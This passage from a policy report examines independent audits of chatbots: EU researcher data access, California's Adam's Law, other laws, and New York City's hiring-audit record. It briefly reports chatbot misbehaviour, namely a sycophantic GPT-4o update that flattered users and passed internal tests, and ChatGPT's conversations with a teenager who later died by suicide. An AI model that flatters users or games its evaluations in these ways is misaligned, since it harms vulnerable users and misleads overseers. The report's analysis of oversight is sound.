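The experiment would still be a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were in those months. The dispute is about whether the result applies at other times. Chatbots change far more often than feeds, so an auditor needs a dated record of every change to the model, instructions and safeguards during a trial.

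### Meta's internal research

Companies also run studies without outsiders, and the public may learn about them only through the courts. In November 2025, Reuters reported on filings in a US lawsuit that described a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the work without publishing it. Meta said it stopped the study because its method was flawed.

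The filings came from lawyers suing Meta, who had an incentive to pick the most damaging documents. Meta's objection could also be partly right, since people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better. But the much larger trial of leaving Facebook and Instagram, described above, also found a small improvement in well-being, so the internal result was at least plausible. An auditor should ask a company to list every study it has started on users' well-being, including those it stopped, and to explain why it stopped them.

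Researchers also need access after a legal settlement, to check whether the agreed protections work. In August 2026, Meta agreed to default time limits and other protections for American teenagers as part of a settlement that still needed a court's approval. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check these measures independently. X withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts. Boutopoulou was also the lead author of a report for a British taskforce that Amy Orben co-chaired. The report found that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

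### Access under European law

The European Union has tried to give researchers a legal right to data, so that they don't have to rely on companies' permission. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains the article's two routes to access.

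Researchers can ask a company directly for public data, such as posts. For private data, they apply to a national regulator, which can award them "vetted" status and require the company to provide the data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They must also study a "systemic risk" to the EU, ask only for data they need, and make their results available to the public free of charge.

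The route to private data opened on 28 October 2025 and has so far been slow. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying that day for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Nearly four months later, they learned that their application had failed on five of seven grounds. The Irish regulator, which made the decision, did not accept their proof that they were eligible researchers because the documents were not in one of its official languages. They accept much of the blame and advise other applicants to treat an application as a legal procedure and get help from their university's lawyers and data security staff.

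Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a mid-September talk in which the speaker reported that no applications had been approved.

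By contrast, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group, is already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* mentions only a request for data, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken an application for an approval.

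Access to public data has worked better, though it varies by platform. X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to another of Bruns' conference reports. The Commission has fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA's transparency rules. It found that charging for access can unlawfully restrict research on public data (Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). X is challenging the fine with US government support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

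### Is any chatbot covered?

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI's new duties, which include independent audits and researcher access, start in January 2027.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT they cover. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function, but many conversations involve no search. ChatGPT may never search the web when a man tells it about his café plan, or that officials are watching him. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission or a court disagreed, researchers might get data on how ChatGPT picks news sources but not on how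 it answers people in distress.

Access to public data is easier to get than vetted access, but it will be much less useful for studying chatbots than for studying social media, because chatbot conversations are private by default. Anyone who wants to study delusional spirals will need vetted access. The scheme does not cover companion apps with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Researchers and companies may also disagree about what data researchers can request. Annabell (2026, *Regulating a floating signifier*) points out that the DSA never defines "data", and that platforms tend to interpret it as anonymised totals prepared in advance. According to Bruns, researchers asked for companies' A/B test results during consultations on the rules. Such results would be especially valuable for chatbots because they can show what a feature caused, but nobody yet knows whether a regulator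 would order a company to share them.

### Protecting users' privacy

The privacy objection is in one respect weaker for chatbots than for social media. In *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, Masiello (2025) points out that a Facebook user's data includes their friends' data, whereas a chatbot conversation has only one human participant, who can consent to sharing it. Masiello's firm advises several AI companies, but the argument is mostly sound. However, it overlooks people the user writes about. For example, the man with the café plan has told the chatbot that his boss is a bully, and his boss has not consented to sharing that conversation.

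Researchers have three main ways to protect users, and each one loses some evidence.

In a **secure room**, researchers read transcripts on a closed system and take away only approved results. The EU's rules allow for such systems, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page from the Croatian regulator HAKOM. Secure rooms keep nearly all the detail in the transcripts but make the findings harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to forbid researchers from sharing the data outside their team, which would stop other scientists from repeating the analysis. A regulator could let a second team into the same room to redo the most important parts. It would also be better if the company did not run the room, since running it would let the company watch what the researchers were looking for.

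Researchers can receive totals instead of transcripts. The Center for Humane Technology suggests copying Sentinel, a US system for monitoring the safety of medicines, in which hospitals and insurers keep their records and send back only the answers to researchers' questions. The main drawback is that researchers can count only what they already know to look for, so they would probably miss a new kind of delusion.

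Totals can also be hard to interpret. The Center advised the lawyers for the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. It reports that, according to court filings, the chatbot mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. An auditor can't tell from that count alone whether the chatbot was encouraging him or repeatedly urging him to call a helpline. That requires reading the conversations, and reading them in order to see how they changed, since he began by asking for help with homework.

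Companies can protect people further by adding a random error to each total, so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in it. If the errors are typically about 20, they would make little difference to a comparison of 2,200 psychotic episodes with 2,000. But they would hide a difference between 8 cases and 2, which might be the first sign that an update had gone wrong.

**Consented donation.** Many chatbots let users export their conversations, so researchers can collect months of history without the company's help and ask the donors about their health. Public collections of donated chats already exist, but the Center for Humane Technology warns that one of the largest, WildChat, consists mostly of conversations with obsolete models.

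Donation can also badly distort how common a harm appears to be. Suppose a chatbot has seriously harmed 1,000 of its 100,000 users, and 2% of the harmed users donate their chats, compared with 10% of the others. Researchers would receive chats from 20 harmed users and 9,900 others, and would estimate the rate of harm at 0.2% when it is 1%.

Combining the methods would help. If the company provided totals for all its users, such as how many send more than 100 messages a day, researchers could see which kinds of users rarely donated and give more weight to the few who did. This would not correct for differences the company doesn't record, such as how frightened or suspicious users have become. For that, researchers would need to go to a secure room and read a random sample of all conversations.

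## What do laws already require?

California and the European Union both require independent audits that cover general-purpose chatbots. California's rules protect children and set a first deadline of 2029. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest platforms and search engines, a group that now includes ChatGPT. Most other chatbot laws require companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human and to prepare for users who mention suicide, but let them check their own compliance.

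### Who Adam's Law covers

California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It applies to anyone who offers a "companion chatbot" in the state, meaning one that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that the chatbot need not be designed for companionship, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too. It excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.

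Most of the new duties apply only to companies that let under-18s use their chatbots. A company that bars children must still check users' ages and publish how it does so. A company can avoid checking ages by giving every user the children's protections. Otherwise, adults have only the protections of an earlier California law, SB 243, which requires a notice if they might mistake the chatbot for a person and a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm.

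The protections for children start on 1 July 2027. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, companies must turn off push notifications and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. Memory must also be off by default, although companies can turn it on for 16- and 17-year-olds with effective safeguards, such as stopping the chatbot from using memory to reinforce conversations on risky topics. Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent the excessive flattery discussed earlier and to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious or simulating romantic interest in a child.

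### What the company assesses and the auditor checks

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risk of four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must summarise its test results, describe its methods and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. The law sets no minimum score. Misinformation counts only if it leads to one of the four harms, for example if a child takes a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice.

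Chatbots already on the market need their first independent audit by 1 January 2029, and those launched after that need one before release. Companies must then repeat the audit every two years, and also before any substantial modification that their risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children.

That extra audit is the one most likely to stop a harmful update, but it depends on the company's own assessment of whether risk has increased. OpenAI's tests of its flattering GPT-4o update looked good, so a similar rule might not have led to an audit in 2025. A company also has a reason to avoid finding an increase, because an audit would delay the update's release.

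The audit mainly covers procedures. The auditor reports on whether the company has established and followed policies that comply with the law, and must also describe the company's safeguards and how it tested them. The auditor can see all documentation "reasonably necessary" for the work, but the company can restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The law does not expressly give auditors access to conversation logs, raw A/B test data or special test accounts.

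Suppose a company tells its chatbot not to overpraise children and checks the result with 50 simulated conversations. An auditor could confirm that the company did this, criticise the small sample and try the public product, but would have no clear right to run thousands of conversations with different user ages and memory settings. This would seriously limit an audit of sycophancy, because flattery may increase only after months of use.

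An audit under this law doesn't lead to a certificate, and a bad result doesn't automatically take the chatbot off the market. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost up to $500 million. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order changes. Children who suffer actual harm can sue over breaches of most of the safety requirements, but not over a missed audit.

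Until 2032, the audit requirement exempts companies with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. That probably includes most firms that sell only companion apps, though these firms may need audits more than their larger competitors do. JCOTS describes a study in which researchers tested 25 chatbots by simulating adolescents in crisis. General-purpose assistants gave specific referrals for help in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1% for companion chatbots.

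### Who may audit

SB 1119 contains two alternative versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a separate law, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September, and California laws passed in 2026 normally take effect by that deadline. If AB 1405 does, most of SB 1119's rules about auditors will come from it.

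AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. Registered auditors can't evaluate their own work or audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Their staff can't seek a job at the company during the audit. Anyone who had a major role in the work under review while at the company must wait 12 months before auditing the company. People can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

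AB 1405's rules are sensible, but the version of SB 1119 that will probably lapse was stricter in some respects. It would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury and explicitly banned companies from making payment depend on the result. AB 1405 requires a signed statement that the auditor followed its rules, but doesn't mention perjury. Its general ban on conflicts of interest would probably still rule out payment that depends on the result.

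AB 1405 does not require auditors to register until 1 January 2029, the deadline for existing chatbots' first audits. A company could therefore hire an unregistered auditor for its first audit in 2028. SB 1119 would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but the detailed independence rules apply only to registered auditors.

California passed a third law, SB 813, covering organisations with particular expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop a process by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations" and suspending any that become unreliable. These organisations can charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

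SB 813 does not require any company to hire the auditors it covers. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is relevant but does not settle the case. The law also states that the process is not a state endorsement of any AI system. The scheme is therefore closer to accrediting auditors than to certifying chatbots.

### Who sees the results

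A company must post a high-level summary of its audit report online within 90 days of receiving the report. It must also send the Attorney General a more detailed summary within 30 business days, with a statement from a responsible officer that the summary is accurate. The Attorney General can request the full report only "for cause", and the company can redact trade secrets and private information. The report then stays confidential, although the Attorney General can use it for enforcement.

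This could leave the state without the evidence it needs to justify asking for more. The Attorney General first sees a summary written by the company, but the strongest evidence of a violation may be in the full report. AB 1405 requires auditors to list gaps in their access and evidence, but SB 1119 does not expressly require either summary to include that list.

Parents will also be able to read each company's child safety policy, which describes its protections in general terms. By 2028, the Attorney General must set up a way for the public to report problems with companion chatbots. None of these provisions gives outsiders the testing and publication rights that the 42 attorneys general asked for.

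### How the bill changed over the summer

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the version of the bill that legislators considered in June. The final law kept independent audits but greatly reduced what others could learn from them.

| Provision | June version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years, and before some riskier updates |
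| Audit standards | Attorney General writes regulations | Auditors use recognised industry standards where available |
| Full audit reports | Attorney General receives them all | Attorney General can request them for cause |
| Researchers' access | Confidential reports and anonymised audit data | No specific route |
| State report on audits | Every year from 2028 | None |
| Risk assessment | Every year, including evidence from actual use | Before a new or substantially modified chatbot is released |
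| Incidents reported to companies | Public can see other people's reports | Public can submit reports |
| Push notifications to children | Off during specified hours by default | Off at all times by default |

Losing researchers' access to audits matters most for the harms covered here. If audits of five chatbots had all suggested that memory weakened crisis safeguards, researchers might have noticed the pattern even though each auditor saw only one product. The June version would not have given researchers users' conversations, so it could not have replaced the kinds of access discussed in the previous section, but it would have helped them decide what to study.

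Cost may be one reason the regulations and public report were dropped. In its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Senate Appropriations Committee expected significant one-time costs for writing the regulations and major yearly costs for the report.

Legislators also considered a broader duty to ensure that companion chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, according to CalMatters (2026). The final law also omits this duty, which would have made it easier for an auditor to argue that a chatbot was unsafe even if the company had followed every procedure.

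Some changes made the law stronger. The earlier version required a yearly risk assessment, which could have come months after a harmful update. The final version requires one before release. Its ban on notifications by default is also broader than the June version's limits on when companies could send them.

### Industry's objections

The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter on behalf of several trade groups, argued that audits need clear standards and that a platform's effects on children are too complex for any auditing firm to assess. It said that even researchers who have spent their careers studying technology have not reached clear conclusions.

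This objection is good against an auditor who claims to measure population-level harm, but much weaker against one who checks whether notifications are off or whether a chatbot refers a suicidal child for help. The Attorney General's regulations could have supplied some of the missing standards. The Chamber objected to giving the Attorney General broad power to write them and wanted legislators to define the role of audits. The enacted law defines that role but leaves many technical choices to auditors.

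The Chamber also complained about cost, reporting that companies subject to European audits had spent millions of dollars, had few qualified auditors to choose from, and had to begin a new audit as soon as the last one ended. The change to auditing every two years partly addresses this, but it was not simply a concession to industry, because Oakland Privacy had also recommended it. Oakland Privacy supported the bill on condition of amendments and wanted the protections to cover adults as well.

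TechNet, another trade group, argued that outside audits do not necessarily make products safer than good internal testing, and that they expose sensitive technical information. It also wanted to see how SB 243 worked before the state added more requirements. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected that audits would cost small firms disproportionately more. The revenue exemption addresses that objection until 2032, though a small company can have millions of young users.

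The Chamber considered "severe" emotional harm to a "reasonable child" almost impossible to define, because a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old may react very differently to the same reply. Legislators kept the phrase, but auditors could make it easier to apply by setting separate criteria for each age group and publishing examples, although children within each group would still differ.

Supporters argued that waiting is also harmful, and that companies should be responsible for harm from products they profit from. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy told the committee that strict default settings would help parents who can't keep up with every new control. These arguments reasonably support requiring safeguards before the evidence is complete, but they don't show that an audit will reveal whether the safeguards work.

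### Virginia's study

A bill from the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have required independent verification organisations to get a licence from a state technology agency before assessing AI systems against standards for preventing injury and property damage. That wording fits physical injury from self-harm better than it fits loneliness or polarisation.

The legislature ordered a study instead. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs JCOTS to evaluate whether such a framework would be feasible. The deadline is 1 November 2026, according to the law firm Williams Mullen (2026). The act does not require any company to undergo an assessment.

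In a separate report in August, JCOTS recommended new chatbot legislation even though the evidence of widespread harm was incomplete. It noted the lack of independent, verifiable safety testing, but its main policy options would have companies file their own risk assessments and incident reports with state health agencies. The state would consult independent academics on guidance for the assessments, which is useful, but outsiders would not carry them out.

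JCOTS wants protections for all users and additional ones for children. It suggests that companies offer a default model with limited sycophancy and make intimate features optional, and that after a year the state review what it has learned. JCOTS acknowledges that Virginia has no designated agency with the technical expertise to oversee such a law, so any new reporting duty might produce documents that nobody can properly evaluate.

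### Other states, and why the counts differ

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all 12 laws require providers to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ten also require protections for minors. They identify no state that requires outside testing, but California's governor has since signed SB 1119, which appears to make California the exception.

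Some laws may still encourage testing. Connecticut bans companies from offering minors a companion bot that could foreseeably engage in specified harmful interactions. A company that had never tested its bot for those interactions would find it hard to defend the product in court. Oregon requires clinical best practices for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has referred them for help, and Hawaii requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. None of these provisions depends on an independent auditor's findings.

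JCOTS gives the number as 16, but it sometimes means 16 laws and sometimes 16 states. Tobey and colleagues count 12 states with companion-bot laws and separately mention at least eight laws on mental-health chatbots. Rhode Island has both kinds, so 19 states appear in at least one group. Without the five states whose laws date from 2025 (New York, California, Nevada, Utah and Illinois), there are 15 laws in 14 states, which is close to JCOTS's figure. The counts therefore probably differ mostly because they cover different chatbots and different years.

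### Federal bills and the medical-device route

In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child-safety protections. JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of this exemption. Congress had not passed a chatbot law when JCOTS published its report in August 2026. The House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to give minors crisis resources and reminders to take breaks.

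Among the other bills, the GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions. The CHATBOT Act would restrict advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence. The SAFE BOTs Act would require disclosures and crisis protocols for minors, and would set up a four-year government study of chatbots' effects on minors' mental health. JCOTS's summaries do not mention compulsory independent audits in any of the four bills. The SAFE BOTs Act would also block state laws on the same matters, which could invalidate parts of Adam's Law without replacing its audits.

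Existing consumer law also covers adults. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Character.AI to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's accuracy and clinical expertise. Such cases can uncover internal evidence, but usually only after people have complained of harm.

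US law generally treats software intended to diagnose or treat a mental illness as a medical device, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not actively regulate some low-risk products. A company that claims its chatbot can do either may need to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective before selling it, depending on the risk and on whether a similar device already exists.

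The same conversation can therefore fall under different rules depending on what the company claims. The café chatbot would probably need FDA authorisation if its maker advertised it as a treatment for depression, but it might not if people with depression used it for comfort without any such claim. Adam's Law partly closes this gap for children by requiring reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot that isn't regulated as a medical device from diagnosing or treating them. General-purpose products can still offer adults emotional support without going through the medical-device process.

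### Free-speech limits in the United States

The First Amendment limits how far US governments can control what chatbots tell people. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argue that a chatbot has no free-speech rights of its own, and that its output may be too far removed from any human's choice for the company's rights to protect it. They rely partly on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that constitutional protection might weaken as AI makes more of the decisions.

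Courts have not settled whether free-speech law protects a chatbot's output. In a lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, a judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the case proceed, but the parties later settled. Legal scholars cited by the committee say that people who carefully shape a model's answers to express their own views may have a stronger claim to protection. JCOTS suggests that users may also have a right to receive what a chatbot writes.

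Limits on notifications, session length and memory are probably easier to defend than rules about political answers. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. A law against "polarising" replies would be even harder to defend than one against false replies, because officials would have to decide which political arguments a chatbot may make.

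Compulsory risk assessments may also be challenged in court. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked California from requiring online businesses to assess whether children might see harmful content, because the requirement probably compelled speech. Adam's Law focuses instead on a chatbot's design and foreseeable injuries, but a company could still argue that assessing emotional harm forces it to express opinions about lawful speech. Checking whether a company has turned off notifications would be less vulnerable to that argument.

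### Audits and risk assessments in the European Union

The DSA covers more of the four harms, and it protects adults as well as children. The largest platforms and search engines must assess systemic risks every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include serious harm to mental well-being, threats to public health, and effects on elections and public debate. Misinformation and polarisation can be among them, and so can sycophancy if it contributes to one of the risks.

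Independent auditors then check compliance at least once a year. They can examine relevant data and premises and question staff, which is clearer access than auditors get under Adam's Law. The company pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have provided certain other services to the company in the previous year. An auditor who is not fully satisfied must recommend changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

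The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to publish their risk assessments and audit reports, although they can remove confidential information. This gives the public more information than California's high-level summary. The European Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA.

ChatGPT's first audit should be complete by about January 2028, a year after its duties start, if it follows the timetable used for the first designated platforms. The audit may not cover conversations that involve no search, because it is unclear how far ChatGPT's designation as a search engine extends.

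The EU's AI Act bans AI systems from using manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability in ways likely to cause such harm. These rules cover adults as well as children, but they do not require a yearly audit of every chatbot.

The Act has separate requirements for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

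This definition would cover an organised campaign that used a chatbot to mislead voters, but probably not accidental flattery of one lonely user, even if it seriously harmed them. Companies must also consider other systemic risks, including risks to public health, but the code sets no separate standard for sycophancy.

Signatories must generally use qualified independent evaluators alongside their own tests. They are exempt if the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

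### China's rules for human-like AI

China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that simulate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft addresses emotional dependence more directly than most US laws do. It would ban companies from designing services to replace users' social relationships or to control users psychologically, and would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation.

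Companies would have to assess safety when they launched such a service, made major changes to it, or reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They would send the assessment to a provincial regulator. Officials could then check the company's work, but this would not be an audit by a body independent of both the company and the state. The draft also bans rumours and content that threatens national security, so its information rules go well beyond protecting users from factual errors. Any final version may differ.

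### Which harms and users the rules reach

In the table, a harm counts as partly covered when a law addresses only a narrower part of it, such as praise to children or threats to elections. "Adults" refers to the main safeguards in each row.

| Law or proposal | Sycophancy | Mental-health harm | Misinformation | Polarisation | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Adam's Law | Excessive praise to children | Yes | Only if it causes a covered harm | No | Only if the company gives all users the children's protections |
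| Other state companion-chatbot laws | Partly, through limits on emotional manipulation of minors | Yes, mainly suicide and self-harm | Mainly claims to be human or a licensed professional | No | Yes for disclosures and crisis protocols |
| US medical-device law | No separate rule | Yes, for products intended to diagnose or treat illness | Only where it affects safety or effectiveness | No | Yes |
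| KIDS Act, passed by the House | No | Crisis resources and break reminders | Disclosure that the chatbot is not human | No | Mostly no |
| EU Digital Services Act | Where it contributes to a systemic risk | Yes | Where it threatens public health, elections or public debate | Where it threatens public debate | Yes, on designated services |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Only if it amounts to prohibited or systemic manipulation | In part | Mainly large-scale manipulation | In part, through manipulation | Yes |
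| China's December 2025 draft | In part, through limits on emotional manipulation | Yes | Yes, including rumours | No separate rule | Yes |

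## Do audits and certificates change what companies do?

Audits clearly changed companies' behaviour in one well-measured case, industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, but only after researchers stopped the companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Other schemes have a weaker record. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, but nobody can tell whether the audits have made hiring fairer.

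### Voluntary certificates and ratings

A company can already get a certificate for the way it manages AI, under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The standard covers, for example, whether the company has set policies, assigned responsibilities and assessed risks. The company hires and pays a certification body, whose auditors read its records and interview its staff. A company that doesn't correct serious failings can lose the certificate, but it can still sell its products.

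Such a certificate covers only procedures, so a parent could not learn from it how often a chatbot flatters children. The audit would still have some value, because a management auditor would ask the company to name who is accountable for responsible AI. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none of them showed who this was.

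Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that certificates should rest on what happens when people use a product. They compare AI to cars, which people trust because each model has passed tests and someone follows up accidents, not only because the factory has good procedures. Without a reliable signal, they write, buyers can't tell a careful company from one that uses the same marketing language, so careful companies gain no advantage. They cite a survey of 56 people in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Investors might therefore welcome a certificate, but it would help them only if bad products failed to get one.

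Outside raters examine products more directly. Common Sense Media, the non-profit whose tests of chatbots with teenagers were described earlier, publishes risk ratings of AI products for families. Its testers use the products much as the public does, so they see replies but not usage logs or internal experiments. Its income includes donations and business partnerships, and it announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, so its independence deserves the same scrutiny as any auditor's. The Mental Health Coalition, another US non-profit, has a newer scheme, the Safe Online Standards, which rates how well online platforms protect teenagers. Companies volunteer to be rated and supply information about their own policies and tools, which gives them more control over the evidence. Neither scheme can force a company with a bad rating to change anything.

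Public ratings may work better when a regulator acts on them. Officials in the Indian state of Maharashtra measure the soot and dust from large industrial plants and publicly rate each one from one to five stars. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports pilot results suggesting that the regulator is more likely to send a legally actionable notice to a plant that is publicly rated. These results don't show that the ratings reduced pollution.

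### New York City's hiring-software law

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to test for race and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The main statistic is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

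For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers may have acted legally, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said they were not. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that fail to, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

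Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This could be a sensible decision for the employer, because a bad ratio is useful evidence for anyone who sues over discrimination, while the maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Chatbot makers already face lawsuits over users' deaths, so they would have a similar reason to keep a bad audit private if they could.

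The law did change some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some had moved away from the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Avoiding the tools may not have made hiring fairer, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

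### What the hiring audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for published audits and found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, so this contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to.

The quality of the evidence varied widely. Some audits used scores from a random-number generator instead of real applicants' scores, so they could not show how the tool treats people. The rules also let employers pool their data, so an employer could post an audit that included little or no data from its own hiring.

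In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women got through, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.9. Another 50 applicants, 10 of whom got through, didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women would be 55 out of 150, and the ratio would be 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check could be below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, which they accept is unlikely. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28%. An auditor of chatbots would have the same difficulty with users who refuse to share their conversations.

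One auditor nevertheless declared that tools had "passed", even when this information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. An employer could have seen this record before choosing an auditor.

Vague rules made such verdicts easier to give. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur point out that the city left auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. California's Adam's Law leaves many of the same choices to auditors.

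The audits were also hard to track over time. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a 2024 report. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. The researchers knew of no public collection of audits kept by the city, so outsiders had to save copies themselves.

### The review of enforcement

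In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city department that enforces the law had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

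The department also relied on complaints, but applicants often can't tell whether software has rejected them. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

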